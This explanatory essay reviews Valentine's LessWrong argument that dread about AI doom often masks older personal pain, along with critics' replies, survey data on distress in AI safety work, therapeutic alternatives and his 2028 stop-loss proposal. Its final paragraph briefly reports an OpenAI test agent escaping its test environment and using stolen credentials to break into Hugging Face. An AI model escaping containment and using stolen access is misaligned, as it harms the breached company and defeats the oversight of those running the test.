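Another critic called the essay a fully general counterargument, meaning one that works equally well against anything people care about. Boston Red Sox fans could be told that they are addicted to suffering and should get sober, and that any reason they give for disagreeing comes from the addiction. An argument isn't wrong merely because it applies widely, and some fans really do wreck their lives over sport. But a doctor who suspects a gambling addiction can ask about debts and lost jobs, while Valentine's bodily test is much worse at distinguishing addicts from other people. By that test, a fan whose heart pounds in the ninth inning is not perceiving reality accurately, because the fan is in no physical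 danger.

Valentine's main defence of his style was that careful language fails the people he most wanted to reach. In his experience, caveats make a message harder for readers in a bad state to hear, because they push those readers back into the thinking they are trying to escape. This is believable, since someone having a panic attack doesn't want a detailed discussion of evidence.

The commenter he was answering accepted that rigour might sometimes have this effect, but wanted LessWrong to keep to it anyway. They used his own metaphor against him, saying that readers should get better at handling careful prose. They objected to his leaving out rigour to get a certain reaction; the lack of rigour alone did not bother them, since plenty of posts on the forum lack it. Valentine replied that he was only doing what an English speaker does when switching to Spanish with a Mexican shop clerk.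 The commenter doubted that the comparison would hold up on closer examination.

A translation keeps the meaning, but "some terrified people are running from an older pain" and "you have to be living in an illusion to be terrified" are different claims, and only the first has much support. Valentine could have written "this may be you" and still kept his prose short and direct.

The essay also upset at least one reader who already lived by much of its advice. Elizabeth limited her involvement with AI risk to an amount she found healthy, kept clients outside the field to stay grounded, and had an interest in trauma processing. Even skimming the essay made her feel awful, agitated and helpless. She treated feeling bad as reason enough to stop doing something, so she stopped reading. She wrote, "You can't fight fire with fire", and thought the essay taught the same lesson it was arguing against,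 that readers cannot trust themselves.

When someone asked her to explain, Elizabeth said that engaging with Valentine was extremely taxing for her, and he offered to stay out of the conversation. Another commenter explained the difficulty with the example of a pupil humiliated in mathematics. The pupil sees a simple method that might work, but tries to copy whatever the teacher once did, and so never learns why anything works. Similarly, a frightened reader could think Valentine was telling them to believe his thoughts instead of their own. The commenter added that anxiety draws attention away from the body, so an essay that makes people anxious also makes its exercise harder.

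This was one reader's reaction, and she had not read the whole piece, but it was a failure by Valentine's own standard, because he had defended the style as better for people in distress. Just after telling readers that they were projecting an inner hell onto the world, he had also written that he hesitated to point this out for fear of creating "even more body alarm".

Valentine replied to Sabien that he had kept coming back to the criticism, believed he saw its point, and had been taking it in. He also strongly disagreed with Sabien's account of what Valentine had been trying to do. He did not say which of the criticisms he accepted.

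### Readers who recognised themselves

Other readers found that the essay accurately described their own lives. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said that it had a lot in common with how they used to operate. They said it would have been "tremendously good advice" for them, both for their own wellbeing and for whether the things they did helped or harmed the world.

Another commenter wished they had been able to read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". They felt they had escaped by sheer luck, and wrote that it could easily have killed them and had killed other people. A third had come to the community at a vulnerable time and suffered severe clinical distress fixed on the ideas they met there. They said rationalist culture had not caused the distress, but that some of those ideas could set off a psychotic breakdown in somebody already in agony. This testimony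 fits Valentine's theory best, because the pain came first and only then became fixed on the ideas.

The most informative account came from a reader who had done "a ton" of brooding over AI strategy as a form of escape. Learning to stop was an important step towards making real progress on the problem, which supports Valentine's claim that the habit gets in the way of the work. The reader would have found the essay scary at the time, because much of their social standing depended on being someone who did this. But looking inward, as Valentine recommends, had rarely got them anywhere. It helped more to become socially secure in other ways and to notice that their way of living was hurting them. They also set themselves strict rules, which they compared to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast rather than making peace with the struggle.

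Some readers qualified Valentine's description. One said they read and listened too much, rather than thought too much, and drowned out their own cares with information. Another said they enjoyed the doom game and that it made them more motivated and confident. They had also noticed many psychotic breakdowns around the field, and had known these were bad but couldn't say why. A third had met many people working on AI risk who seemed driven by fear, and many others who were grounded and playful and did the work because they thought it was the best thing they could do.

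These accounts show that Valentine's description fits people other than himself, but they are much weaker evidence that his advice works. Most of these readers had not tried it. They were looking back on a bad time that had already ended, and said the essay would have helped. One credited luck with getting them out, and another credited friends and rules.

One commenter thought the two camps were misunderstanding each other. In this account, people who had been caught in the fear and then got free knew both conditions and agreed with Valentine. People who had known only the fear or only its absence couldn't see the contrast Valentine was drawing, and argued with details. This is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular objection, because somebody still caught in the fear and somebody who has never felt it may write the same comment.

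A poll in the comments came closest to a count. Its author asked whether readers' personal experience resonated with "what you take Val to be pointing at", posted the possible answers as separate comments, and told people to mark the one that felt right. The poll can't show how common the pattern is among rationalists, because it missed anyone who didn't read far enough into a long argument to find it, including people who closed the page, as Elizabeth did. Voters also had to decide for themselves what the question meant, so a yes could come from someone who once lost sleep over AI or from someone who accepts the whole theory of buried pain. But gjm and Valentine were arguing about whether the description fits everyone or only some people, and a few honest answers on each side are enough to answer that question.

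## What is known about distress over AI risk, and Valentine's revised claim of 2025

About a year after the essay appeared, one of its reviewers on LessWrong proposed testing it by checking whether bodily stress makes people less effective. The reviewer suggested sorting people in AI safety by effectiveness, perhaps by their own estimate, and then measuring their stress, but warned that this would show a correlation more easily than a cause.

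Valentine liked the review but replied that his claim was about delusion rather than stress, and that nobody could yet measure whether someone's work made AI safer on balance. For example, he said nobody knew whether Yudkowsky had on balance sped up AI development while scaring people. The reviewer suggested prediction markets, where people could bet on whether AI would kill everyone if a particular researcher took a holiday. But one person's holiday would change the odds by far too little to show up in a market.

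The reviewer's own study would also be hard to interpret, because people who think the stakes are enormous probably both work harder and worry more. The most stressed researchers could therefore be the most productive even if stress harms their work. Following the same people over several years, or offering help to a randomly chosen half of them, would give a clearer answer.

### How common the distress is

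The most detailed figures on people in the field come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who studies human behaviour, discussed on a podcast in 2026. The 80 respondents worked on AI safety, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
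| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent had six problems. Just over half said their problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning, but found it hard to rest, stay motivated and keep work out of their personal lives.

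Eighty volunteers are a small sample, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The published figures also don't separate AI safety from animal welfare, but they look more like chronic strain than the terror Valentine described. The most common complaint, difficulty switching off, fits his picture of people who cannot leave AI alone, but people in other demanding jobs, such as junior doctors, could have the same difficulty.

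A reader of the results made a similar point by comparing them with surveys of young academics. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the reader suspected that people in AI safety were flattering themselves when they blamed the importance of their work for distress that long hours and competition cause in any field. Someone replied that AI safety has plenty of money, whereas young academics are badly paid and insecure. The first reader answered that much of the field depends on short fellowships and grants. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many fellows therefore spend their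 time applying for the next position, which could explain why they sleep badly without any fear of extinction or old emotional wound.

Clinical reports give more detail but no counts. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov (2023) described patterns he had noticed as a psychotherapist for people working in AI safety, each under an invented name. Alex quits a job at a company that fights ageing, because AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway, and wonders whether to bother flossing. Bella is frightened because nobody can tell her how long is left. Chang's family listens politely but doesn't care. Dmitry works until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. Every organisation Ezra applies to turns him down. Francesca finds the arguments for extinction risk solid, but starts to doubt herself because eminent scientists laugh at them.

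Of the six problems, only Bella's is mainly fear. A reader with no connection to AI safety recognised all six in themselves. Ivanov agreed that the problems occur elsewhere but said he saw them far more often in his AI safety clients than in his other clients. This is one therapist's impression, and people in the field may have come to him because he specialises in these problems.

Surveys of the general public mostly measure belief in AI risk rather than distress over it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. In September 2026 the therapy company Thriveworks reported that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). The two polls used different questions and samples, and some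 of the anxious people may be worried about their jobs. But if belief in the danger were enough to cause distress, the second figure should be much closer to the first. Either many people who expect catastrophe are not upset by it, as Valentine's comparison with the shooting would suggest, or people can answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

The largest study, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025 about their fear of changes that AI may bring to their own lives. The sample was matched to the German population by sex, age and region. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, and scores were highest among groups such as women, older people, retired people and those with little education. Most LessWrong users are not in these groups, and fearing changes to one's own life is different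 from expecting everyone to die.

By autumn 2026 therapists were hearing more about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry (Coleman, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that the staff he had left behind were frightened too (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). Both are well placed to notice a change, but neither gave figures.

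None of these figures measures psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include fixed false beliefs or hearing voices. Evidence about psychotic breakdowns around the rationalist community still comes from individual accounts, such as those of 2021 and those under Valentine's essay. A person can expect AI doom without being psychotic. A reader of Ivanov's post asked how to find a therapist who wouldn't mistake such talk for paranoia. Another replied that the worry was by then so widely discussed that only a bad therapist would diagnose paranoia on that basis alone.

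### Treating the fear as reasonable

Bella's therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious, because now even her therapist doesn't understand her. A coach who works with people in AI safety describes a milder version of this problem, in which clients spend most of a session explaining the technology or are immediately reassured that somebody must have it under control. Unlike Bella's therapist, Valentine accepted that the danger might be real. But a reader in Bella's position who was told "Y'all are hallucinating" could easily have felt just as misunderstood.

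Ruby's longer guide of 2025 starts from the opposite assumption. Ruby put the chance of things going well at perhaps 3 or 5 per cent, and regarded grief as a fitting response. The guide's first step is to let the feeling be there, without liking it or putting everything into getting rid of it. Ruby argued that almost any emotion is bearable and that fighting one makes it worse, but did not ask anyone to accept the end of the world itself. The second step is to pursue whatever is still worth having, including good meals, time with a child and useful work, even if dread somewhat spoils them. Ruby adapted this advice from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practise making room for painful thoughts while acting on what they value.

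Like Valentine, Ruby thought people should stop running from what they feel, and that desperation to escape a feeling spoils the work it drives them to do. Ruby also warned that people can mistake a strong emotion for certainty about the belief behind it, and that depression makes every forecast gloomier. Ruby suspected that people who can think of nothing but doom have an additional mental health problem, and recommended exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which patients face what frightens them without performing their usual ritual for relief. If the ritual is another evening of reading about AI, a therapist using this method would tell the patient not to do it, which is very close to Valentine's instruction.

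Ruby and Valentine differ over what the feeling is about. Ruby thought it was about AI, so the only honest ways to change it were to correct one's beliefs or change the world. Ruby refused to cope by avoiding the subject, and chose to look at the doom too much rather than too little because nearly everyone else looks at it too little. Valentine would ask whether somebody who feels obliged to keep looking is free to stop. That is a reasonable question, but nobody can answer it from the guide alone. A reader can still follow Ruby's advice without first deciding where the pain came from, which is a considerable practical advantage when nobody has a good way of finding out.

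The 2023 directory, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, lists Valentine's essay among more than a dozen other approaches. Its compilers, Chris Scammell and a member called DivineMango, advise readers to pick what suits them. Sabien, who had criticized Valentine's prose line by line, is listed with an alternative written with Gretta Duleba. Sabien advises people to judge themselves by whether they did their best in the circumstances, so that even the end of the world would not count as a personal failure. Yudkowsky defends sorrow as a rational response to terrible things. Salamon, whose view is closer to Valentine's, thinks it can make sense to exhaust oneself in a short emergency, but that for most people AI is not that kind of emergency because the work will last for years.

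Some of the advice depends on the odds of an AI catastrophe. A writer called Justis compares a 2 per cent risk of one with the roughly 1 per cent lifetime risk of dying in a car crash and the 14 per cent risk of dying of cancer, and concludes that people can plan their lives around such dangers as they always have. This comparison may comfort someone who accepts the 2 per cent figure, but it doesn't help Ruby.

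There is little evidence that any of this works. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says its earlier groups may have gained participants four to eight productive hours a week, but this is its own estimate and covers a wider audience than AI safety. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests why ordinary therapy might help. It counts fear of catastrophe as one of five kinds of anxiety about AI. Media stories, expert warnings, a habit of expecting the worst and a low tolerance of uncertainty may all strengthen that fear. Therapists already work on the last two in people who worry about illness or money, and they can do so without ruling on whether the feared thing will happen.

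### Valentine's proposal for 2028

The 2023 reviewer had hoped for a follow-up that took account of the critics. Valentine came closest to writing one with *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025). Rationalists then had two publications on their minds. *AI 2027*, published that April, was a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, was still forthcoming, and Valentine had ordered it in advance. He asked rationalists to pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", but he wasn't asking anyone to change course before then.

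A friend of Valentine's had compared talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine suspected that forecasts of doom might work the same way, with each missed date replaced by a slightly later one while the mood kept darkening. He wanted something like a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price. Investors set the price in advance because it is hard to think straight once the share is falling.

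Valentine offered a new hypothesis about the cause. His father used to say that people who cannot face their own death project it onto the world, and so turn plausible concerns into the end of everything. Valentine had come to doubt that it was all about death. He asked readers to suppose that many very clever people were hurt by something like not being held as infants, before they had words or even a sense of other people. The pain then affects how they see the whole world. The infant inside can cry only by describing that world as horrifying and persuading others to agree. Their agreement feels a little like being heard, but the infant cries louder because nobody has picked it up.

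This mechanism differs from the one Valentine proposed in 2022, when he described thinking about AI as a drug that keeps pain out of sight. In the 2025 version, talking about AI is a cry for help that expresses the pain and is meant to draw a response, so it requires listeners, which the earlier mechanism did not. Valentine did not comment on the change, but he said he wasn't attached to the details.

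Valentine again drew his evidence largely from his own life. At a retreat in about 2015, he was explaining how humanity ignored its real problems when the facilitator, who didn't follow all of it, said he seemed upset and offered him a hug. He accepted and began to cry. The story shows that he was unhappier than he had realised, but not that his unhappiness, or anyone else's, began in infancy.

Valentine made the claim far more cautiously in 2025 than in 2022, when he had treated the wish to discuss the real AI problem as a symptom. He wrote that he was unsure whether what he described was happening on LessWrong, and that readers confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore the idea as "a hard-to-falsify distraction". When a commenter accused him of saying that the risk was all projection, he replied that he gave this a probability close to zero, but not zero. One reader thought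 he had taken the criticisms of the earlier essay to heart, and another found the new post less annoying.

#### Frightening people into action

Much of the post makes an argument that does not depend on infancy. Valentine argued that for about two decades, people worried about AI had tried to frighten others into giving money, joining the research or frightening still more people. In his analogy, this works if a house is on fire, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, the occupants still die and are exhausted as well. He said he had seen fear lead people to deceive others about what projects were for and to justify bad means by their ends, and that he had not always been blameless himself. He also thought the strategy might have backfired, since CFAR had arguably helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

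Nobody can keep up an emergency response for twenty years, and Salamon had reached a similar conclusion without any theory of trauma. Valentine had weaker evidence for some of the behaviour he complained of. When a commenter asked where respected members called outsiders "NPCs" (computer-controlled characters in a video game), he said his impression came from conversations and Twitter, and that he had come across the word most often about ten years earlier.

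Valentine wanted people to have something to aim for as well as something to avoid, just as a toddler holding a poisonous marker pen will let go of it more readily if offered a colourful whisk. Several critics of his theory liked this part. One thought people bond over short AI timelines because a shared worry is the nearest thing they have to a shared purpose, which would explain the mood on the forum without assuming an injury in infancy. Another, Nate Showell, proposed that doom is attractive because it excuses people from smaller problems, such as doing the dishes.

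#### The trouble with the date

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought the critical period would come between about 2032 and 2037. He estimated that the proposed test made no sense for roughly 80 per cent of the predictions on record. Even the *AI 2027* team thought 2029 more likely than 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said he had expected things to move that fast, but that his estimate had since slipped to a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028.

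Reaching January 2028 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that one will never happen. For example, someone might see a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe before 2028, a 60 per cent chance of one later, and a 20 per cent chance of none at all. If 2028 arrives safely, the last two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75 and 25 per cent. The total risk has fallen only from 80 per cent to 75.

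Valentine conceded the point. He had thought people were making predictions that events could soon refute, but wrote, "Turns out, approximately nope." Another commenter thought the policy was backwards, because people who expect a crisis in the 2030s should rest now and work hard later. Valentine agreed, and said he had proposed a later date only because he didn't think he could persuade anyone to relax right away.

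Valentine still wanted to know what people could observe by 2028 that would show whether distress was driving the predictions. If the answer was nothing for at least a decade, he said, it began to sound like astrology. His suspicion is understandable, but a real danger ten years away would leave people just as unable to name such an observation. He also wrongly framed the choice as one between a world heading for doom and a world in which frightened people imagine it. A commenter pointed out that terror can be present or absent in either world. Valentine's own comparison supports this, since a person trapped in a burning building may also be having a panic attack, and the fire and the panic would need separate responses.

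Two tests suggested in the comments could be run before 2028. One was to look at what people choose to talk about. The commenter who proposed it thought that forecasts of when AI will arrive are gripping but matter less to strategy than the attention they get would suggest, while research into the inner workings of AI systems matters more and grips people less. The commenter guessed that most people in the field follow the emotional pull, and that Valentine's account is basically right about them and wrong about the rest. But people disagree about what matters to strategy, so a judge who already shares Valentine's suspicions will tend to confirm them.

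The other suggestion, and the best test anyone proposed, was to track people's mood with a standard questionnaire or heart-rate data from a watch, and see whether they feel worse when they become convinced of the danger and better when they stop believing in it. If their mood improves as their estimate of the danger falls, the fear was probably about AI. Valentine's account gains support if they stay just as frightened and find something else to fear. Kokotajlo had already said it was pleasant to see his forecasts lengthen again after several years of shortening. Another commenter said their low periods had little to do with forecasts and much more to do with where they were working. Valentine loved the idea and offered to help design a study, but said he was poorly suited to running one.

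By December 2026, thirteen months before Valentine's date, the situation felt different from how it had in mid-2025. In July an OpenAI test agent had escaped its closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key staff who remained there publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe. The break-in bears on whether AI is dangerous, because it didn't depend on anyone's childhood, though it falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone. It doesn't explain why a particular person lies awake. Valentine had expected things to look steadily more dire by 2028 whether or not hidden pain was behind the talk, so the darker news of 2026 doesn't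 favour his explanation or its rivals.
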